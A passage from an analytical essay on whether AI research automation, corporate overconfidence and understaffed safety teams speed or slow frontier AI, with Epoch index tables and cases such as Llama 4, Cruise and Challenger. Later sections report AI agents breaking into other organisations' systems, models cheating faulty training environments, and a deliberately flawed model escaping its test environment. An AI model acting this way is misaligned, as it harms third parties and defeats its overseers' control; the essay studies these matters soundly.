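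New methods can speed up progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

### Why employees report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees report far greater gains than any of these estimates. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the average from a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain isn't the same as the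 company's.

METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In its early 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less, though neither estimate ruled out no change. The true gain may be much larger, because the later experiment missed developers and tasks that stood to benefit most from AI.

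Code output is also a poor guide. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. If coding originally took half an engineer's time, output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the rest of the job isn't a strict bottleneck, or that engineers are writing a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

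The employees could be right about their own productivity even if Anthropic's progress has only doubled. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, twelve times as much labour yields 1.85 times as much research with unchanged compute. At an elasticity of one, labour need only have grown about 3.6-fold to yield 1.9 times as much. The two explanations fit the past year about equally well. But at an elasticity of 0.5, research output can never exceed twice its starting level without more compute, so Anthropic has nearly exhausted the gains from extra labour. At an elasticity of one, each further doubling of labour raises output by another 41 per cent.

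METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, which favours the second explanation. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in that finding.

### Whether AI researchers would keep speeding up

In Noahpinion, Smith summarises the case against expecting an explosion. The writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. This doesn't contradict METR's findings, because METR also examined unreleased models. Even thezvi, who expects very rapid acceleration, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump in otherwise steady progress.

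The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated, but they find that each further gain requires more research spending. Their model suggests that new ideas in AI are getting harder to find.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks automated researchers will overcome such obstacles. Because AI works about ten times as fast as people and needs no nights or weekends off, he expects each automated researcher to do roughly fifty times as much work per week as a human. If labour and compute are weighted equally and compute stays fixed, fifty times the labour would raise research output sevenfold at an elasticity of substitution of one, but would not quite double it at 0.5.

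Whitfill and Wu work out when research by AI would lead to explosive growth. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at this rate:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

The constant θ sets the overall scale. A lower φ means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is at most one because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers and compute stays fixed. If the elasticity is above one, growth explodes when φ + λ is greater than one, which is at least possible. If the elasticity is below one, growth explodes only when φ alone is greater than one. Whitfill and Wu consider this second condition implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused the explosion without AI.

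A shortage of researchers therefore slows AI less as the systems improve, while the supply of research compute may come to matter more. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules restricting research compute. Lifland's proposed cap would restrict it, and a company couldn't get around the cap by hiring more people or running more copies of its model.

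## Whether corporate hubris slows AI or only the company that shows it

A developer with plenty of chips and researchers can still waste both. Its managers may back the wrong method, promise a model their teams can't build, or ignore an engineer who tells them the method isn't working. If AI executives are often overconfident, their mistakes could slow AI without anyone intending it. But a mistake that delays one company by a year might delay frontier AI by much less, because that company's rivals keep working.

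### Telling hubris from bad luck

Almost any failed project looks overconfident afterwards. To keep "hubris" from being just another word for failure, a case should meet three conditions:

1. Managers stated their confidence before anyone knew the outcome.
2. They dismissed or overrode a specific warning.
3. The result fell well short of what they had promised.

A company that gives a project a one-in-four chance of success and then fails doesn't meet the conditions for hubris. The condition about warnings is the hardest to check, since companies rarely publish their internal arguments and every large project has doubters. A warning counts for more if it came from people who knew the work and if it identified what later went wrong.

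These conditions can identify hubris in a particular failure, but they can't show whether overconfidence is harmful on average, because the sample excludes managers who ignored a warning and succeeded. To answer that question, researchers need a measure of overconfidence that doesn't depend on the outcome.

### What overconfident managers do

Economists first studied corporate hubris in takeovers. Roll (1986) proposed in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* that companies often overpay for other companies because their managers trust their own valuations too much. Suppose a company is worth its market price of $100 million, and five possible buyers value it at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. Their average is right, but only the two who overvalue the company have a reason to offer more than the market price, so the winner will probably pay too much.

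Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate later measured overconfidence by how chief executives handle their own money. A chief executive's salary, reputation and shares all depend on one company, so a prudent one will usually cash in stock options once they are worth a lot. One who holds on is betting that the price will rise further. Among large American companies from 1980 to 1994, chief executives who held on made more acquisitions, especially ones that destroyed value. The effect was strongest in companies with plenty of cash or room to borrow. Some of these executives might have held on because they knew good news that the market didn't, but on average they gained nothing by waiting.

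The results for innovation are quite different. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012) studied the years 1993 to 2003. Companies with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and invested more in research and development. They also obtained more patents, and more citations to those patents, even after allowing for that spending. Hirshleifer and colleagues reported in the paper's 2010 version that overconfident managers achieved more innovation only in innovative industries, and that their companies did not have lower sales, returns on assets or market value relative to assets.

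University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says* describes similar work by the economist Alberto Galasso, who found that overconfident CEOs boost innovation more in competitive markets. He suggests that this is how overconfident managers survive despite their bad acquisitions.

AI is both innovative and competitive, so if these findings carry over, overconfident leaders probably speed it up on average. But it is far from certain that they do. The studies show correlations, which may arise because the boards of promising companies prefer confident leaders. Patents are also a loose proxy for progress at the frontier. And a leader who holds on to stock options is optimistic about the company but may still listen to an engineer's warning.

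The findings help explain how hubris could hurt a company but help its field. Suppose a research project costs $1 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth $5 billion to the company and $20 billion in total, because other companies could use the idea. A manager who knows the odds expects to lose $0.5 billion and turns the project down. A manager who believes the chance is 30 per cent expects to gain $0.5 billion and goes ahead. Because the true chance is still 10 per cent, the overconfident manager's company loses $0.5 billion on average, while everyone together, including the company, gains $1 billion.

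### Substitution and the follower gap

When a developer does stall, substitution limits the damage to the field, because rivals do the work that the stalled developer would have done. How well this works depends mainly on the follower gap, which is the time until another developer matches the leader's best model. Suppose the leader loses *x* months, the follower gap is *g* months, and the same setback costs the follower *y* months. Then:

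delay to the frontier = min(x, g + y)

If rivals are unaffected, *y* is zero and the delay can't exceed the follower gap. With a gap of three months, a leader that loses two months delays the frontier by two months, and one that loses a year or goes bankrupt delays it by three. A company that isn't in the lead causes no delay unless it holds the others back.

Epoch AI has published the scores and release dates needed to estimate *g*. Its own analysis measures how long each model led the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the 17 leading models since then have led for a median of about seven weeks. But OpenAI often broke its own record, so those figures don't show how long rivals took to catch up. Epoch doesn't report the gaps below, which are calculated from its full table.

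| OpenAI model | Release | Score | First rival to match it | Months to match | Months until a rival took the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Grok 4 (a tie) | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 | 3.4 |
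| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | None by mid-June 2026 | – | – |

The last two columns differ when OpenAI improved on its own model before anyone else took the record. For example, DeepSeek matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, but by then OpenAI had released o1. The months to match are the better guide to delay, because they show how much later the world would have had a model of that quality without OpenAI's.

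The follower gap for GPT-5.5 Pro depends on which edition of the index is used. Claude Fable 5 came out 1.5 months later and scores 161.00 in the full table, 0.29 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, so on those scores the gap was longer than 1.5 months. The September edition put Claude Fable 5 ahead, as did another edition that ProPakistani reported, which gave it 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160. On those scores the gap was 1.5 months. The index can't reliably separate the two models, so neither estimate deserves much trust.

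By mid-June 2026, rivals had matched twelve of OpenAI's record scores, after a median of about three months. GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year, and no lead since has come close to that. A disastrous failure at OpenAI in 2023 might have delayed the frontier by most of a year, while one in 2025 would more likely have delayed it by a few months.

Deleting every OpenAI model from the table lowers the best score on 9 June 2026 from 161.29 to 161.00, or about a week of progress at 15 points a year. That date makes the drop look small, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day. A day earlier, the drop would have been three points, or about ten weeks.

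### What rivals learned from the leader

Removing OpenAI from the table doesn't remove its influence on its rivals' scores. They saw what OpenAI had done and learned from it, so without it they would probably have reached the same scores later than they did.

Reasoning models are a good example. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it explained that training the model to reason at length improved its results, and that the results kept improving as the model spent longer on a problem. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek had to work out much of the method itself, but it knew there was a method to find. That knowledge lets a company commit its researchers and chips with far more confidence, and may also make it feel more pressure to release its own model quickly.

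In the formula, *y* includes the help that rivals lose. IFP estimates that copying saves Chinese developers about six and a half months, which suggests how large that loss could be. If the follower gap is three months, losing that much help would raise the maximum delay to nine and a half months. The six-and-a-half-month estimate is probably too high for Google or Anthropic, which do more of their own frontier research and have more compute.

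The objection is strongest against a claim that OpenAI never mattered. It is weaker when a leader stumbles today, because rivals keep what they have already learned from it and lose only what they would have learned from its next models. A stumble can also help rivals, and *y* could even be negative, if the leader's researchers leave for other companies or its data centres come up for rent.

The gap between the leading developer and its followers may not stay short either. If one developer automated its research well before the others, its lead could grow to a year or more. Its managers' mistakes would then affect progress at the frontier as much as OpenAI's would have in 2023.

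### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

In July 2024 Meta was close to the frontier. Its largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, scores 128.99 on Epoch's index, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leader. That month Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. In January 2025 he predicted that Llama 4 would become the leading model.

Meta reportedly postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because it did poorly on tests of reasoning and mathematics. Meta released two versions, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It had entered an experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots. That version ranked second, and the one released to the public ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had used different models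 for different benchmarks to get better results.

Maverick scores 133.04, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released eleven days earlier, scores 144.92. OpenAI's o1-preview had passed Maverick's score almost seven months before Maverick's release, so Meta had gone from nearly matching the leader to being far behind in less than a year.

Meta then rebuilt its AI division. It held back Behemoth, a much larger version of Llama 4. In June it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. It recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with very large offers, and in October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams. The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and scores 154.57. OpenAI had reached that level in December with GPT-5.2 Pro, so Meta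 was now about four months behind.

Llama 4 clearly meets two of the three conditions for hubris. Zuckerberg made his forecast in public, and the model fell far short of it. The evidence that he overrode warnings is weaker. Meta delayed the release because of bad test results, as a manager who listens to warnings would, but it still released a model it had reason to think was disappointing.

Meta's lost year did not clearly slow the frontier. Between the releases of Llama 4 and Muse Spark, the best score rose by 13 points, slightly less than the usual 14 or 15 a year. But that small shortfall depends on the dates chosen. OpenAI released o3 eleven days after Llama 4 and GPT-5.5 Pro fifteen days after Muse Spark. Between those two OpenAI releases, just over a year apart, the best score rose by 14 points. Meta had not held the record at any time since GPT-4's release, so a large effect would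 have been surprising.

The failure did change who supplied freely downloadable models. Llama had been the best-known family of them. On 29 April 2025, less than a month after Llama 4, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-235B, a freely downloadable model that scores 139.61, more than six points above Maverick. Developers who wanted to build on an open model could switch to it.

Meta may still have slowed the frontier a little by holding chips and researchers that its rivals could have used better. Suppose, as a made-up upper limit, that it wasted 15 per cent of the world's AI compute for the whole year, and that other developers would otherwise have shared those chips in proportion to their existing compute. Each would have had about 18 per cent more compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that is worth about three weeks of progress. The real loss was probably smaller,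 because Meta used many of its chips to run its social networks and would have kept them anyway.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a self-driving car company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, never recovered from its failure. GM promised in 2017 to launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019, but missed that date. In 2021 it told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

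In August 2023 California regulators allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire chief had objected that driverless cars kept getting in the way of emergency crews. Cruise wanted to expand quickly, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, complained that people were sensationalising its mistakes.

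On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Regulators said Cruise had not initially shown them the part of the video showing the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, among other things.

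Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road. Vogt resigned in November, and in December the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later, after spending more than $10 billion.

Cruise fits the definition of hubris better than Meta does. Its managers made bold promises and dismissed a public warning from people who dealt with its cars every week. But the fit is imperfect, because the fire chief was worried about blocked streets and fire engines, not about a car dragging an injured person. Managers showed the clearest overconfidence after the crash, when they misjudged how regulators would react to an incomplete account.

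Meanwhile, Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 150,000 in October and 250,000 by April 2025. It had offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020, so it was already ahead of Cruise, which was in second place. Losing Cruise therefore could not directly delay Waymo.

The crash may have delayed Waymo as well. In February 2024 California regulators suspended Waymo's application to expand into Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco, but they approved it on 1 March. If Cruise caused that suspension, it delayed Waymo by only weeks. Waymo may also have expanded more cautiously than it would have otherwise, and its growth figures can't rule that out. It had one less competitor to worry about, too.

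These figures measure how fast people adopted driverless cars. They show that customers and cities could turn to a surviving company, but they are weaker evidence about research. An AI developer that copies the leader's methods could lose more when the leader fails than Waymo lost when Cruise did.

### A failure with nobody to take over

The Space Shuttle is a case where the stalled organisation had no substitute. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of Challenger, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100,000 flights, while many engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In all, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

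Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, its engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, because the cold could stop rubber seals in the boosters from working properly. They had no experience of a launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), and the forecast was far colder. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. A seal failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

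This case meets all three conditions. The managers had given an absurdly low estimate of the risk, experts had warned them about the part that failed, and the result was a catastrophe.

The next Shuttle flew 32 months later. NASA had no other vehicle that could carry astronauts, and it had designed some of its most important spacecraft to launch on the Shuttle. The Hubble Space Telescope, planned for launch in October 1986, did not reach orbit until April 1990. NASA had no follower for that work, so *g* in the formula was effectively infinite and all of NASA's lost time became delay.

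Where rivals existed, they took over some of the Shuttle's work. Soviet cosmonauts kept flying, and Europe's Ariane rockets launched many of the commercial satellites that might otherwise have gone up on the Shuttle. The same act of hubris therefore delayed astronomy by more than three years but mostly just changed who launched television satellites.

Frontier AI currently looks more like the satellite business, because several developers are within a few months of each other and can sell similar products to the same customers. It would look more like Hubble if a government gathered the country's best researchers and most of its chips into a single project. Such a project might be easier to control than a race between companies, but one stubborn manager could then delay all frontier development.

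### Failures that reach every developer

Substitution also fails when a setback hits every developer at once. If the follower is three months behind the leader and a shared shock delays both by twelve months, the formula gives a delay of the full twelve months. Overconfidence at a single organisation could have this effect if every developer depended on that organisation.

The most exposed point is probably the supply of chips. Several companies design AI processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

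Intel planned to sell chips made with a new 10-nanometre process from around 2016, but it didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019. Its chief executive at the time, Bob Swan, later blamed the delay partly on an overly aggressive target, which Intel had set because it was used to beating the odds. TSMC had a comparable process ready in 2018, so Intel's rival AMD could use it to win customers from Intel. If TSMC made the same mistake now, AI companies would have far fewer alternatives. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but they would need years to replace most of TSMC's output.

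One developer's financial trouble can also slow the others. If a large company failed to pay for the data centres it had ordered, lenders might charge all the others more, and an investment bust would delay even well-run developers.

Developers might also share a mistaken belief about today's methods, which would be more serious if none of them were pursuing an alternative. In early 2025 it became clear that making models larger was not enough to stay in the lead. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI used about 18 times as much compute to train GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. If every company had relied only on size, the whole field might have stalled for a while. But several were already working on reasoning models, and the best score kept rising.

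Public reaction is the hardest of these links to predict. Italy gave up nuclear power after an accident in the Soviet Union that Italian engineers had nothing to do with. Gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, suffered similarly.

In September 1999 an eighteen-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. US regulators found that the researchers had treated him even though his ammonia levels exceeded the trial's limit, and that they hadn't promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The regulators suspended the university's gene-therapy trials and supervised trials elsewhere more closely. Many investors lost interest. The United States did not approve its first gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

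One death explains only part of that wait. The viruses that researchers then used to carry genes into the body were dangerous, and some children in a later French trial developed leukaemia. That danger also helped the reaction spread, because other laboratories used similar viruses and regulators could infer something about their risks from a death in one trial. After the Cruise crash, by contrast, regulators could look at Waymo's separate technology and safety record and let it continue.

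AI developers are probably more like the gene-therapy laboratories. The developers train similar models by similar methods, so when one company's agents break into another's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, a regulator has good reason to wonder whether other companies' agents would do the same.

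## Whether understaffed safety and security teams slow AI or speed it up

AI developers employ safety and security teams to prevent break-ins like the one by OpenAI's agents. A safety team tests models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them behave as people intend. A security team protects the company's systems and models from thieves and, increasingly, from its own agents.

A shortage of safety and security staff can slow a company down or speed it up. If every model needs the team's approval before release, the shortage delays releases. If managers can waive or shorten the review, an overworked team is easier to bypass, and the company may move faster than it would with a fully staffed one.

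### How a queue builds up

In the standard model of a queue with a single server, requests arrive at random, the team reviews one at a time, and some reviews take longer than others. If the team is busy a fraction *u* of the time:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

Reviewers need some slack because requests tend to come in bunches. When reviewers are busy 80 per cent of the time, the average wait is four times the review time, and at 95 per cent it is 19 times. If a team that is busy 80 per cent of the time loses a tenth of its capacity, the average wait more than doubles, and if it loses a fifth, it never catches up.

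If every model waits four weeks for review, each comes out four weeks later, but the time between releases stays the same. Releases become less frequent only when requests arrive faster than the team can handle them.

Managers may not tolerate a queue like that. Suppose a review takes one week on average, and managers waive any review that hasn't begun after four weeks.

| Requests as a share of what the team can handle | Average wait if nobody can skip the review | Share that skips it if managers waive it after four weeks |
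|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 week | 4% |
| 80% | 4 weeks | 10% |
| 95% | 19 weeks | 15% |
| 200% | Grows without limit | 50% |

A safety or security team that receives twice as many requests as it can examine would halve the pace of releases if its approval were compulsory. If managers could bypass the team, half of the requests would go through unexamined, and none would wait more than four weeks.

An understaffed review team can speed up releases by spending less time on each model and missing faults that would take time to fix. A review delays a release by the time spent waiting for it, carrying it out and fixing what it finds. Suppose a well-staffed team takes four weeks and finds, in one model out of four, a fault that takes eight weeks to fix. The average delay is six weeks. If managers give a smaller team one week, and it finds such a fault in only one model out of twenty, the average delay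 is 1.4 weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could save more than a month per model by having fewer people look for faults.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. Evaluators had spent six months on GPT-4 but now got days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources for testing.

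OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. Critics also objected that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models rather than the final ones. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

If automated tests find the same problems in less time, OpenAI has become more efficient and isn't hiding a shortage of testers. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, and one current tester called the change reckless. The reports are fairly good evidence that OpenAI stopped letting long tests delay its releases, but much weaker evidence that it had too few testers. City AM links the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and a larger team would still have had only a week to test.

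Cutting testing from six months to one week probably brought OpenAI's release forward by much less than six months, because engineers can prepare a product for sale while their colleagues test it.

Limited capacity at METR, an outside evaluator, also doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI in 2026. Answering a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity. OpenAI released the model anyway. Several other organisations did test it, and METR had early access to it for a longer project.

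OpenAI also told the institute that outside evaluators finished their safety tests only after many of its own teams could use the model. A backlog at the evaluators would therefore have kept the model from customers but not from OpenAI's researchers. That matters because the frontier includes models a developer has built but not released.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then. According to Fortune (2024), the team never received anything close to that. A source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year. Quartz adds that OpenAI's vice president of research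 repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra processors.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, with Leike complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved their team and folded its work into broader research. According to Fortune (2024), at least eight more researchers had left by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

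The team did research and didn't approve releases, so a shortage of compute there couldn't create a backlog of releases awaiting approval. Denying the team compute may have sped OpenAI up slightly by leaving more for everything else. If the team would otherwise have used 5 per cent of the company's compute, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rest of OpenAI gained about a week of progress. At 20 per cent, it gained about a month. Both estimates of the time gained are probably too high, since the team did get some compute, and the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which became a smaller share of the total as the company grew.

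The team complained of too little compute, and hiring more researchers would have left each of them with even less, so a shortage of staff was not the main problem.

### How many people work on safety

Developers rarely publish the size of their safety teams. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, a Bloomberg column from early 2026. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 per cent. Glass.ai put Anthropic's safety staff at 119.

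Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, so it probably missed people who don't advertise what they do. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who look for bugs in return for rewards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but wouldn't supply their own. Anthropic said it had embedded safety across its key teams. That may well be true, and if so, any count would depend on who qualifies as safety staff.

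The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Five companies answered its survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). Another approach is to measure the share of a company's publications that are about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that OpenAI does better on this measure than its reputation suggests, although the uncertainty ranges for the companies overlap or nearly do. Companies also choose what to publish, so this share may differ a lot from the share of researchers who work on safety.

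An exact headcount wouldn't show whether a team was understaffed, because that also depends on its workload. About a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize. The Bloomberg columnist cites this as an example of how companies get outsized credit for small humanitarian projects, but it also shows how much a small team can do.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published independent grades of what companies do with their staff. Seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. They failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades used evidence up to 3 June, before anyone had disclosed that summer's break-ins.

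The three companies with the best safety grades also had the strongest models. This doesn't show that safety work speeds up development, since a rich company can afford both good researchers and a large safety team. But xAI's experience suggests that neglecting safety isn't enough to make a company fast. One former employee claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever" there, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, and people were leaving partly out of frustration that its model, Grok, had failed to catch up.

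### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, gives the clearest account of an overloaded review process. Models train partly in environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. Some environments are faulty and let a model earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and people then decided what to do about them.

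By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. The bottom row of the table above covers this case, where requests exceed capacity. The backlog didn't stop training at first. Some faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have, sometimes because reviewers had wrongly dismissed a monitor's warning as a false alarm.

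Then Anthropic made the review binding. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the process, and required staff to recertify every repaired environment before using it. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments during the freeze. The staff shortage had probably let training run faster for a while, but the company later lost some of the time it had gained.

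Anthropic's security team had a similar problem. The company had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, so in early April it began a company-wide push to strengthen them. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more people than Glass.ai had found in Anthropic's entire safety staff. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

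Reassigning engineers therefore slowed Anthropic's products and probably slowed its research a little. Any effect on the frontier is hard to see. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5 in June, and even a full month's delay would have been too small to show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The actual delay was probably shorter than that, since Anthropic froze changes to the environments but didn't stop all training.

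The push began before Anthropic knew of the incidents it disclosed in July, so it wasn't a reaction to them. It also missed the tests that outside partners were running. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, the earliest of those incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were run, so nobody had to wait for a review.

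### What more staff could fix

Understaffing is easy to confuse with other problems that make safety work ineffective. Hiring would help with some of these problems much more than others.

| Problem | Example | Limits of the evidence | Would hiring help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | Anthropic had more training environments than it could vet | The company's own account, without staff numbers | Yes |
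| Poor procedure | Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection in tests | The company's own diagnosis, before an independent review | A little |
| Weak authority | OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisers, according to the Future of Life Institute | Doesn't reveal how often they do it | No |
| Commercial pressure | OpenAI cut testing to days, according to City AM | Anonymous sources at one company | Not while the deadline stays the same |

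The July incidents were mainly failures of procedure. Anthropic's models reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured an outside test environment, and the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Even many more reviewers following the same routine might have missed the error.

When a company ignores a safety team that has enough people, the most likely reason is that the team has too little authority. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 before a safety presentation to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). This is only his side of the case, but if he is right, xAI had someone to raise the problem and fired him.

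Commercial pressure can also weaken rules that would require a delay after a bad test result. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Meanwhile, the share of advertised jobs related to sales rose from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI over about a year, according to Epoch AI. These advertisements suggest which departments the companies were most eager to expand, but they don't measure staff numbers, and a company can sell more without testing less.

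### Using AI to fill the gap

Developers increasingly use AI to do safety work that would otherwise require more people. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models reads the full record of what its internal coding agents do and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Anthropic had Claude, without human help, train other models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including privacy violations.

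This could shorten a review without making it worse, which would speed up releases without reducing safety. That is a good reason not to judge safety work by headcount alone. But Anthropic concedes that measuring the success of such research is enormously challenging, and a public test covers only failures that somebody has already thought of.

Automation can also move the queue somewhere else. Anthropic's monitors could examine every environment, but a person still had to decide on each warning, so better monitors could create more work for staff. AI also gives reviewers more to check by helping engineers produce more. If AI doubles the number of requests and makes reviewers only 50 per cent faster, a team that was busy 60 per cent of the time will be busy 80 per cent of the time, and its queue will grow even though both engineers and reviewers are more productive.

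### The effect before an accident

Before anything goes wrong, understaffed safety and security teams probably speed AI up slightly. At the leading developers, managers can usually shorten a review, overrule it or let their own researchers use a model before outsiders have finished testing it. So an understaffed team causes fewer delays than a full one, which would find more problems that needed fixing.

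Understaffing safety teams speeds up releases much more than it speeds up progress at the frontier. Leaving safety jobs empty frees some people to improve models, but too few to matter much. If a developer moved one in twenty of its researchers into safety, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would arrive only about ten days later, assuming researchers and compute had equal weights with an elasticity of one. Skipping tests could bring a release forward by weeks or perhaps months, but the developer can usually keep working on the next model during the tests.

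Some of the time saved by understaffing these teams is lost later. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The company's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. A developer that fails to catch such faults may have to repeat training even if no accident occurs. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that it had learned to cheat.

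A law such as the one Amodei proposes could reverse the effect, since no company could waive an official review to save time.

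## Whether the incidents and pauses of 2026 changed the pace

In summer 2026, AI agents from several companies got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their training, and OpenAI later cancelled the release of a new model. These events are the closest thing so far to a test of whether safety failures slow AI, but the test is rough because the two companies stopped at about the same time and nobody knows exactly when their models would otherwise have been ready.

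### The incidents and their stated causes

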